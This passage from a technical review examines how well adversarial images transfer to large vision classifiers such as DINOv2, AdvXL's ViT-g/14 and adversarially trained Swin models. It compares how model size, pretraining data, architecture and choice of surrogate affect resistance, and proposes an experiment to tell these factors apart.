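DINOv2 also becomes less resistant to transferred images when the attack improves. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images on iBOT-B, a self-supervised transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on MSN-B, MAE-B and DINOv2-B. All four are Base-size transformers with about 85 million parameters. MSN-B and MAE-B were also pretrained on ImageNet, while DINOv2-B was pretrained on 142 million selected images. The perturbations were larger here, at 32 decibels, which is a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels.

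| Target | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | Momentum (%) | SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN-B | 85.8 | 75.1 | 50.5 | 17.9 |
| MAE-B | 71.5 | 49.5 | 38.3 | 13.5 |
| DINOv2-B | 90.5 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 39.2 |

SIA makes several copies of the image, transforms separate blocks of each copy at random and averages the gradients. PGD succeeded against DINOv2-B 5.5% of the time and SIA 56.7% of the time, though DINOv2-B was still the most resistant of the three models.

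iBOT is a favourable surrogate, because DINOv2's training method borrows from it. A ResNet-50 might do worse. The result also concerns the 86-million-parameter version, and DINOv2-g may be harder to fool.

Even a surrogate that starts with the target's exact weights can stop working once the target has changed enough. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images on the public DINOv2 and tested them on versions adapted to ImageNet in different ways. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% without fine-tuning of the encoder, 10.4% after LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged), and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. MAE and MSN showed the same pattern, although images made with a classification loss did more damage to their fully fine-tuned versions, reducing accuracy to 77.1% and 75.7%. Fully fine-tuning a public encoder may therefore protect a company's model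 against images made on the original, but these figures don't show that the model would resist an attack on its new weights.

Filtering the input can have a similar effect. Belousov and colleagues blurred adversarial images made on the bare DINOv2-S before the same network classified them. Accuracy rose from 0% to 88.60% for PGD images and from 0.39% to 69.72% for SIA images, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 4 percentage points.

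Their own defence adds Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels and a blur, accuracy on SIA images was 79.55%, or 77.33% when the attacker imitated the dithering while making the images. The attacker imitated the rounding but apparently not the blur, which would be easy to include, so a fully informed attack might reduce accuracy further.

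Increasing model size helped more with the dithering defence than with no defence. Under SIA, three-level dithering without a blur gave retrieval scores of 72.0 for DINOv2-S, 82.8 for DINOv2-B and 88.9 for DINOv2-L. This may be only because the larger models are better at processing the rough images that dithering produces.

### Adversarial training with a billion parameters

Filters leave the network as easy to attack as before. Adversarial training changes the weights θ to make the worst perturbation within the budget less harmful:

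minimise over θ: the average of max J(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximum is a direct attack on the model being trained. Each training step must rerun the attack because the weights have changed. A three-step attack needs three extra gradients per image, so training takes about four times as much computation as usual. This is why researchers long confined adversarial training to fairly small models and datasets.

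AdvXL, the method that Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, presented in 2024, cuts the cost by dividing training into a long, cheap stage and a short, expensive one. For its largest model, a ViT-g/14 with 1,013 million parameters, the schedule was:

1. Train on 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, using a two-step attack. At this size, the network processes only 36 patches per image.
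2. Continue on 38.4 million samples at 224 × 224 pixels, or 256 patches, using a three-step attack. Finish with 6.4 million samples at 336 × 336 pixels.

The second stage has less than 1% as many samples as the first, but it is necessary. In tests with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, training only at 112 × 112 pixels gave 39.3% accuracy under a 20-step direct attack. Adding a short second stage at full size raised this to 52.5%. Using full-size images in both stages gave 54.5%, but quadrupled the computation for the first stage.

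Most of the samples came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.3 billion images with captions instead of labels. A frozen text encoder turns each caption into an embedding. During training, the attack pushes an image's embedding away from its caption's embedding, and the weight update moves it back.

The finished ViT-g/14 labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The AutoAttack result was the record in 2024, 11.4 points above the previous best, from a Swin-L with 197 million parameters. The ViT-g/14 also did better than earlier models under two kinds of attack budget it had not trained for, which limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel value.

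More data and more parameters worked best together. The next table gives accuracy under the 20-step direct attack for smaller AdvXL models.

| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | First-stage samples (millions) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 58.3 |
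| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2,560 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 68.2 |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H, which has about twice as many parameters, added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Moving from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14, the largest model in the range, added 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues report no transfer attacks, but the AutoAttack result gives an approximate ceiling for them. At 4/255, transferred images should fool the ViT-g/14 on no more than about

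(83.9 − 71.0) / 83.9 ≈ 15.4%

of the images it first labels correctly. The ceiling is approximate because AutoAttack may miss some perturbations that work. It also says nothing about budgets of 8/255 or 16/255. Still, the ViT-g/14 is a foundation-scale classifier in the strict sense, and no comparable limit exists for undefended models of its size, because direct attacks fool them almost every time.

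### Transferred images against adversarially trained targets

Transfer results do exist for smaller robust models, and transferred images fool these models far less often than direct attacks do. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues found that adversarially trained targets kept 94.17% accuracy under the combined attack with an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 35.70% for undefended targets.

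Some of the strongest robust models of that period came from ARES-Bench. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, adversarially trained several architectures and found that transformers gained more than convolutional networks. Swin did best, with over 60% accuracy under direct attack at 4/255. However, the training made the models worse on most of the sets of unusual photographs.

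In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) later attacked four of these models and three older robust ResNets. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. The last column gives the result of the best of ten transfer attacks, most of them made on an ordinary WideResNet-50-2.

| Adversarially trained target | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack success (%) | Best transfer attack (%) |
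|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 50.53 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 43.84 | 2.92 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 42.87 | 2.78 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 28.01 | 1.04 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 27.14 | 0.91 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 25.95 | 1.07 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 25.98 | 1.14 |

The attacks worked well against undefended models. LGV, which gathers many versions of the surrogate by training it further at a high learning rate, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90.11% of images but the robust one on only 2.92%. In a test with a larger perturbation budget, apparently 16/255, LGV succeeded on 15.16% of images against the robust ResNet-50, and running five times as many iterations raised this to only 16.39%.

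How well these models resist direct attack does not reliably predict how well they resist transferred images. ResNet-18 was the easiest to attack directly but did slightly better than the other two ResNets against the best transfer attack. Doubling the size of ConvNeXt or Swin made AutoAttack a little less successful but left the transfer rates about the same.

A clearer example is an ensemble of a robust Swin-L and an undefended ConvNeXt V2, with 394 million parameters in total. It ranked second among robust models under AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled the old robust ResNets. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the undefended model is the cause, because images made with ordinary surrogates are effective against it. Combining a robust model with a large undefended encoder to regain clean accuracy could create the same weakness.

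### When the surrogate is adversarially trained

Attackers can also download robust models and use them as surrogates. In TA-Bench, switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the robust targets' accuracy from 94.17% to 86.37%, more than doubling their error rate. In *RobustBlack*, the gain was larger for some attacks. GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections, succeeded against the robust Swin-L on 0.53% of images with an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate and on 8.16% with a robust one.

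Djilani and colleagues also measured the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different architectures and sizes. This cosine is the cos θ in the earlier approximation, and its increase is consistent with the increase in transfer.

Robust surrogates lowered attack success against an undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35.19 percentage points. GHOST's success rate fell from 49.36% to 17.95%.

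*Defense That Attacks* reports the opposite for undefended targets. The experiment used four small surrogates, including DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny, and eight larger targets of 5.5 million to 119 million parameters. Each model had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack, at 16/255, follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The table gives average accuracy on the attacked images and, in brackets, the success rate implied by comparing it with the targets' average clean accuracy.

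| Surrogates | Undefended targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% (58%) | 48.09% (25%) |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% (66%) | 13.16% (80%) |

The robust surrogates did better against both kinds of target. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on visible parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of fine texture. Other networks also use those parts, so a perturbation that disrupts them should fool many networks. The evidence is a comparison of which pixels mattered most to each network in a few images. This is suggestive but doesn't test the cause.

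The two studies probably reached different results because their surrogates differed in robustness relative to the attack budget. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models with a budget of only 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255. Its robust DenseNet-121 was only 8.14% accurate under a direct attack at 5/255, so the 16/255 attack easily fooled it. In *RobustBlack*, the surrogate was much more robust and the attack budget was only 4/255, so many images probably failed to fool even the surrogate. The low training budget in *Defense That Attacks* also makes the 80% figure weak evidence about strongly defended targets such as AdvXL's.

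TA-Bench, with a budget of 8/255, falls between them because a robust ResNet-50 surrogate helped I-FGSM against undefended targets but weakened the combined attack. So an attacker facing an undefended foundation-scale classifier can't assume that a robust surrogate will help. In *Defense That Attacks*, the largest undefended target, EfficientNetV2-L with 119 million parameters, kept an average of 51.5% accuracy on images from ordinary surrogates and 47.1% on images from robust ones. Robust surrogates helped the attacker less against this model than they did on average across all eight targets.

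## Separating the effects of size, pretraining data and architecture

The largest classifiers differ from ordinary ImageNet models in size, pretraining data and architecture, so a low transfer rate against one of them does not show which difference is responsible. A few studies come close to varying one factor at a time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) provides several of these comparisons because its 18 ImageNet targets include the same transformers in several sizes. The table lists its results alongside those of other studies. The perturbation budgets range from 1/255 to 16/255, so success rates are comparable only within a row.

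| Factor | Study | Held fixed | Varied | Attack success (%) | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mahmood and colleagues | ResNet-50 surrogate, BiT family, ImageNet-21K | 23 → 965 million parameters | 55.3 → 24.4 | higher |
| Size | Yu and colleagues | ResNet-50 surrogate, ViT family | 22 → 86 → 307 million parameters | 12.1 → 7.1 → 2.9 | higher |
| Size | Yu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 surrogate, DeiT family | 6 → 22 → 86 million parameters | 53.1 → 60.3 → 63.8 | lower |
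| Data | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Four ResNet targets, four ViT surrogates | ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K → JFT-300M, for both models | 1.8 → 1.4 → 2.0 | no clear change |
| Data | TA-Bench | ResNet-50 surrogate, ViT-B architecture | DeiT-B → ViT-B (ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K) | 52.4 → 51.7 | no clear change |
| Architecture | *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* | Input size, listed pretraining data | ResNets → ViT | 0.96 → 0.30 (a combined score) | higher |
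| Input size | Mahmood and colleagues | ViT-B/16 surrogate, ViT-L/16 target | 224 → 512 pixels | 89.1 → 39.6 | higher |
| Surrogate | Yu and colleagues | ViT-L/16 target | ResNet-50 → ViT-B/16 | 2.9 → 78.6 | lower |

ResNet-152x4, in the first and fourth rows, is the only target near a billion parameters, and JFT-300M is the only web-scale dataset.

### Model size

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers with 0.5 million to 144 million parameters and concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does. The study measured transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of models, but it based this conclusion on how small a perturbation direct attacks needed. AlexNet, a 2012 network with 60 million parameters, was the hardest to fool, although the VGG networks have more than twice as many. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and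 Inception families, deeper networks were slightly harder to fool than shallower ones.

The study also found that more accurate models were easier to fool. For the models with the best combinations of accuracy and resistance, the pixel change that a targeted direct attack needed, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about

0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

AlexNet mislabels 43.1% of ordinary ImageNet images, so the formula gives 0.038, or about 10 levels out of 255. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 models, mislabels 17.3%, which gives about 3 levels. The trend can't continue much further, because the formula reaches zero at an error rate of 11.8%, and a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M is already at 11.7%.

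Later results contradict the trend. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger models, which are usually more accurate, tended to resist direct attacks better at a budget of 1/255. Among ResNets trained only on ImageNet-1K, PGD succeeded on 97.4% of images against a model with 45 million parameters and 86.9% against ResNet-152x4, which has 965 million. But the benefit seems to level off. With JFT-300M pretraining, PGD succeeded on 77.4% of images against a ResNet with 401 million parameters and 79.2% against ResNet-152x4.

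Yu and colleagues provide the clearest comparisons of transferred images within one model family. They used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted how many of the images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. The next table gives results for PGD and for the random resizing attack of Xie and colleagues. The parameter counts come from the usual public releases.

| Target | Parameters (millions) | ResNet-50 surrogate, PGD (%) | ResNet-50 surrogate, resizing (%) | ViT-B/16 surrogate, PGD (%) | ViT-B/16 surrogate, resizing (%) |
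|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 22 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 57.6 | 87.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 2.3 | 7.1 | – | – |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 36.4 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-T/16 | 6 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 53.1 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 22 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 27.6 | 60.3 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 86 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 29.5 | 63.8 |

When the surrogate was a ResNet-50, larger targets in both families were harder to fool under all nine attacks. When it was ViT-B/16, larger targets were not always harder to fool. DeiT-B, the largest of the three DeiTs, was the easiest of them to fool under four of the six attacks, including both in the table. The most likely explanation is that DeiT-B shares more weaknesses with the surrogate, which has the same architecture and size.

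Errors on clean images can't explain this reversal. All the surrogates classify the 5,000 images correctly, but DeiT-T and DeiT-S were not surrogates, so their rates may include some images that they mislabel without any attack. Removing any such errors would lower the rates of these two smaller models and make the reversal larger.

### Pretraining data

Most benchmarks can't isolate the effect of pretraining data because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the most common setup is to train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset. ARES-Bench has eight suitable pairs of models, but its written results do not cover how pretraining changed their resistance to transferred images.

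ViT-B and DeiT-B share an architecture, but ViT-B is usually pretrained on about ten times as much data. The extra data gave ViT-B no clear advantage in TA-Bench, and Yu and colleagues found the same. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 with random resizing fooled each of the two models 7.1% of the time.

The study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues covers the widest range of datasets. They used four ViTs and four ResNets, each in three released versions: trained only on ImageNet-1K, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and pretrained on JFT-300M. The ViTs have 86 million or 307 million parameters, and the ResNets have 45 million to 965 million. The team paired each ViT with one ResNet, crafted adversarial images on each model with eight steps of PGD, and tested them on the other model. The table gives success rates averaged over the four pairs.

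| Pretraining of both models | ResNet images on ViTs (%) | ViT images on ResNets (%) | Direct attack on ViTs (%) | Direct attack on ResNets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ImageNet-1K | 1.1 | 1.8 | 79.6 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | 0.4 | 1.4 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| JFT-300M | 0.4 | 2.0 | 84.7 | 82.7 |

More data made the ResNets harder to attack directly but had no consistent effect on transfer. Adversarial images made on ResNets seem to work slightly less well against ViTs with extra pretraining, but this pattern disappears with FGSM, where the corresponding rates are 1.2%, 0.6% and 1.2%. All the transfer rates are so low that a few images can change their order.

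Pretraining had a much larger effect on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. ResNet-152x4 labelled 11.6% of them correctly without extra pretraining, 30.0% with ImageNet-21K and 51.2% with JFT-300M. Learning to recognise difficult photographs evidently doesn't improve accuracy on adversarial images by a similar amount.

The experiment also never changes the target's pretraining while keeping the surrogate's fixed, which is the case that matters most for foundation-scale targets. If web-scale pretraining protects a target by teaching it different patterns from the surrogate's, this design would miss the effect.

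Mahmood and colleagues varied the surrogate's pretraining while keeping its architecture and the target the same. The target was a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The attacker had 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, used the target to label them, and trained a ViT-B/32 surrogate on those labels. The target's accuracy on the transferred adversarial examples was 92.4% when the surrogate started from random weights and 53.0% when the surrogate had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

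A shared pretraining dataset could explain the difference, but so could the surrogate's quality. A ViT trained from scratch on about 5,000 small images is likely to be a poor classifier. In the same experiment, even a VGG-16 without pretraining was a better surrogate, leaving the target at 84.4%.

The joint fit in the 36-model study can't settle the question either, because its data coefficient is very uncertain and concerns visible changes instead of transferred images.

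### Architecture

Early work found that adversarial images transfer best between models of the same family. In 2018, Su and colleagues reported transfer rates near 100% between ResNets of different depths, and similar rates within the DenseNet and VGG families, but often much lower rates between families. Images made on VGG networks were the exception and transferred well to all the other models. The main test let pixel values change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the usual limit of 16/255.

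Mahmood and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers in 2021, using perturbations of up to about 16/255. Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time and ViT-L/16 18.8% of the time. Those made on a ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time and ResNet-50 44.0% of the time.

Adversarial images can transfer poorly even between networks of the same broad type. BiT-50x1 is a 50-layer ResNet, but it uses a different normalisation method from ResNet-50 and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Images made on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, less often than images made on a transformer did.

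In 2023, *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* tried to hold the pretraining data fixed by comparing six models, all listed as pretrained on ImageNet-1K. The models had 26 million to 87 million parameters. The researchers froze each encoder, trained a new output layer on a different dataset, and ran ten steps of PGD at 4/255. They combined the success rates against each target into one score, where lower means more resistant. On CIFAR-100, the ViT scored 0.30, three models classed as hybrids averaged 0.60, and two ResNets averaged 0.96.

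DeiT, one of the hybrids, has the same number of parameters as the ViT and nearly the same design. The study calls it a hybrid because it learned partly by imitating a convolutional network. The gap between the ViT and the hybrids may therefore come partly from training. The usual public ViT-B was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the six models may not all have been trained on the same data.

Yu and colleagues found a wide gap between architectures. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 with random resizing fooled DenseNet-121 85.4% of the time and ViT-B/16 7.1% of the time. The best attack also depended on the target's architecture. LinBP did better than SGM against DenseNet-121 (92.9% vs. 84.6%) but worse against ViT-B/16 (9.5% vs. 13.4%).

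In later benchmarks, transformers also resist ordinary attacks from convolutional surrogates, but recent attacks such as OPS narrow the gap. The low transfer between architectures in 2021 and 2023 was partly due to the attacks available then.

### Choosing a surrogate

Most of these studies fix a perturbation budget and count how many images fool the target. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) instead measured how large a perturbation the attacker needs. They took only the direction of the perturbation from the surrogate, then found the smallest step in that direction that made the target mislabel the image.

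They compared this with a direct attack and with a query attack that uses no surrogate but sends the target 2,000 trial images. If d stands for the average size of the perturbation each attack needs, the score is

T = (d_query − d_transfer) / (d_query − d_direct)

A score of 1 means the transfer attack is as good as a direct attack, and 0 means it is as good as the query attack. Suppose the direct attack needs an average change of 0.2 levels and the query attack needs 9.7. A surrogate whose images need 5 levels scores (9.7 − 5)/(9.7 − 0.2) ≈ 0.49. One whose images need 12 levels scores about −0.24, so the attacker would do better without it.

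The test covered 100 images and 48 ImageNet models, none with more than about 100 million parameters. The attacker could not use a surrogate from the target's own family. With the random resizing attack, a surrogate picked at random scored an average of −0.16, and the best surrogate for each image scored 0.52.

An attacker can get most of this improvement without knowing the best surrogate in advance. Maho and colleagues propose FiT, a rule for choosing a surrogate that multiplies how similarly the surrogate and target label 200 ordinary images by how well the surrogate's adversarial image fools the attacker's other models. FiT scored 0.40, compared with 0.18 for similarity alone. With three surrogates, FiT scored 0.64, compared with 0.43 for a random choice.

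Surrogates with architectures similar to the target's usually worked better, but not always. For example, EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate for MixNet-large than MixNet-medium was. A benchmark with one fixed surrogate therefore measures both how hard the target is to fool and how well the surrogate suits it.

### Clean accuracy, input size and distance from the surrogate

Differences in clean accuracy can look like differences in resistance. In the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ViT-B/32 correctly labelled 72.0% of the transferred images when trained only on ImageNet-1K and 80.9% when pretrained on JFT-300M. Most of this 8.9-point gap existed before the attack, when the models' accuracies were 73.0% and 81.2%, a difference of 8.2 points. The attack succeeded on 1.4% and 0.4%, respectively, of the images they had first classified correctly.

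Input size can have a much larger effect. Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L/16 on adversarial images made using a ViT-B/16 with 224-pixel inputs. The 224-pixel version mislabelled 89.1% of them, and the 512-pixel version mislabelled 39.6%. One likely reason is that enlarging an image from 224 to 512 pixels stretches a 16-pixel patch to about 37 pixels, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the target's patches.

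The results for adversarial images made using ResNet-50 fit this explanation, because a ResNet does not divide the image into patches. These images fooled the 512-pixel version of ViT-L/16 slightly more often than the 224-pixel version (24.7% against 18.8%). The larger input therefore protected ViT-L/16 only against the surrogate that resembled it.

Patch size can also matter more than model size. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 88.9% of the time and ViT-B/32 57.1% of the time. ViT-L/16 has over three times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 but the same patch size, while ViT-B/32 has about the same number of parameters but larger patches. But images made on ViT-B/32 fooled ViT-B/16 84.1% of the time, so a difference in patch size doesn't always prevent transfer.

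The result can depend most of all on the distance between surrogate and target, meaning how differently the two networks respond to the same perturbation. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, random resizing fooled ViT-L/16 on 2.9% of images when the surrogate was ResNet-50 and on 78.6% when it was ViT-B/16, with the same budget. A benchmark using only the ResNet-50 surrogate would have made ViT-L/16 look almost immune.

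### Does scale protect, or only make the target unlike the surrogate?

If scale itself protects the target, the gradient term in the earlier approximation, ε × ‖∇J_target‖ × cos θ, would be smaller, or the loss would have to rise further before the target's prediction changed. If the target is only dissimilar to the surrogate, cos θ would be smaller, and a better surrogate can raise it.

Good evidence that scale protects a model comes from comparing a small and a large target that are about equally far in size from the surrogate. ViT-B/16 has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S/16 and about a quarter as many as ViT-L/16. All six attacks that Yu and colleagues ran with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate fooled ViT-L less often than ViT-S. PGD, for example, fooled ViT-L 36.4% of the time and ViT-S 57.6% of the time. Images that ViT-S misclassifies even without an attack account for at most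 about 4 points of its rate, assuming the weakest attack corrected none of those errors.

ResNet-152x4 provides a second argument. Mahmood and colleagues found that adversarial images made on its small relative BiT-50x1 fooled it about as often as those made on ResNet-50 (24.9% and 24.4%). This suggests that it did not resist the ResNet-50 images only because the two networks differ, since BiT-50x1 should then have been a much better surrogate. ResNet-152x4 also kept 60.9% accuracy under a one-step direct attack, compared with 28.7% for BiT-50x1. But direct attacks with PGD and momentum reduced both to 0%, so perturbations that fool the larger model still exist within this budget.

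The strongest evidence that transfer depends on the similarity between surrogate and target comes from experiments that attacked the same targets using both similar and dissimilar surrogates. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues attacked two BiT models with about 23 million and 400 million parameters. Adversarial images made on a small ResNet fooled the smaller BiT model 22.5% of the time and the larger one 11.8% of the time, so size seemed to halve the success rate. When they trained a second copy of each model and used it as the surrogate, the attack succeeded every time against both. However, the copies probably started from the same pretrained weights as the targets, which would make this close to a direct attack.

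The DeiT results support the same conclusion and don't have that problem, since DeiT-B was most resistant to adversarial images made with ResNet-50 and least resistant to those made with ViT-B/16. BLIP2, which has a billion-parameter image encoder, also looked much less resistant when the attacker used a pool of CLIP encoders instead of ImageNet surrogates.

For models of up to about 300 million parameters, the surrogate's distance from the target appears to matter more than the target's size. With random resizing, changing the surrogate shifted ViT-L/16's error rate by 76 points. Changing the target from ViT-S to ViT-L, with a nearby surrogate, shifted the error rate by 9 points under the same attack and 21 under PGD. Near a billion parameters, the evidence is thinner and less clear, because ResNet-152x4 resisted near and distant surrogates equally well, but only under old attacks.

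### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would train every combination of the following:

- **Size:** about 90 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters.
- **Architecture:** ViT and ConvNeXt.
- **Pretraining data:** ImageNet-21K, a web collection cut to the same 14 million images, and the full web collection.

This gives 18 targets. The smaller web collection helps separate the effect of the images' source from the effect of their number. All the models should use the same self-supervised training method, because ImageNet-21K has labels while web images usually have captions. They should also take 224-pixel inputs and be fine-tuned the same way on ImageNet-1K, and all the ViTs should have the same patch size.

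Each target would be tested on adversarial images from up to four surrogates. The first is a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, a common choice that matches the targets in neither architecture nor pretraining data. The second is a ConvNeXt-B with the same training, which matches half the targets in architecture but none in pretraining data. The third is a separately trained copy of the smallest model with the target's architecture and data. The fourth is a separately trained copy of the target. This copy must start from different random weights, or attacking it would be almost the same as attacking the target directly.

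The two explanations predict different results as the target grows:

| Measurement | If scale itself protects | If scale only adds distance |
|---|---|---|
| Success of ResNet-50 images | falls | falls |
| Success of images from a separately trained copy | falls | stays about the same |
| Perturbation needed for a direct attack | grows | stays about the same |

The ResNet-50 row is the same in both columns, so a benchmark that uses only an ordinary surrogate can't distinguish between the explanations, however many large targets it includes.

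Several perturbation budgets are necessary because differences between models disappear when the budget is very small or very large. At 1/255, almost none of the images in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' study transferred. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* uses 4/255 because the success rate against many models was 100% at 8/255. Testing at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 should cover the range in between. Random noise of the same strength would serve as a control.

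The method of Maho and colleagues could then separate the two effects within each target. If the loss must rise by m before the target changes its answer, the approximation gives the perturbation sizes needed as

d_direct = m / ‖∇J_target‖ and d_transfer = m / (‖∇J_target‖ × cos θ)

so that d_direct / d_transfer = cos θ. Both m and the size of the gradient cancel. Suppose a small target needs 0.2 levels for a direct attack and 5 for a transferred one, a ratio of 0.04. If a large target needs 0.4 and 10, the ratio is unchanged and the large model is simply harder to fool. If it needs 0.2 and 10, the ratio halves and the extra resistance comes entirely from distance. The ratio is only a guide, because the approximation is less accurate for perturbations as large as 5 or 10 levels.

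With 5,000 images that all the targets classify correctly, each success rate would have a sampling error of at most about 1.4 points either way. One attack would require at most

18 targets × 4 surrogates × 5 budgets × 5,000 images = 1.8 million classifications

That is less than one and a half passes through ImageNet-1K, so nearly all the cost is in training the models.

Starting with existing models would take fewer resources. The ARES-Bench heatmap already covers the effect of pretraining data for models of up to about 300 million parameters, so publishing the rates for its eight matched pairs would require no new attacks. Public CLIP encoders could be used to test size and architecture, since they come in both ViT and ConvNeXt versions, some with close to a billion parameters or more. They would not be enough to test the effect of web data at a billion parameters, because that requires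 a model of the same size and architecture pretrained only on ImageNet-21K.
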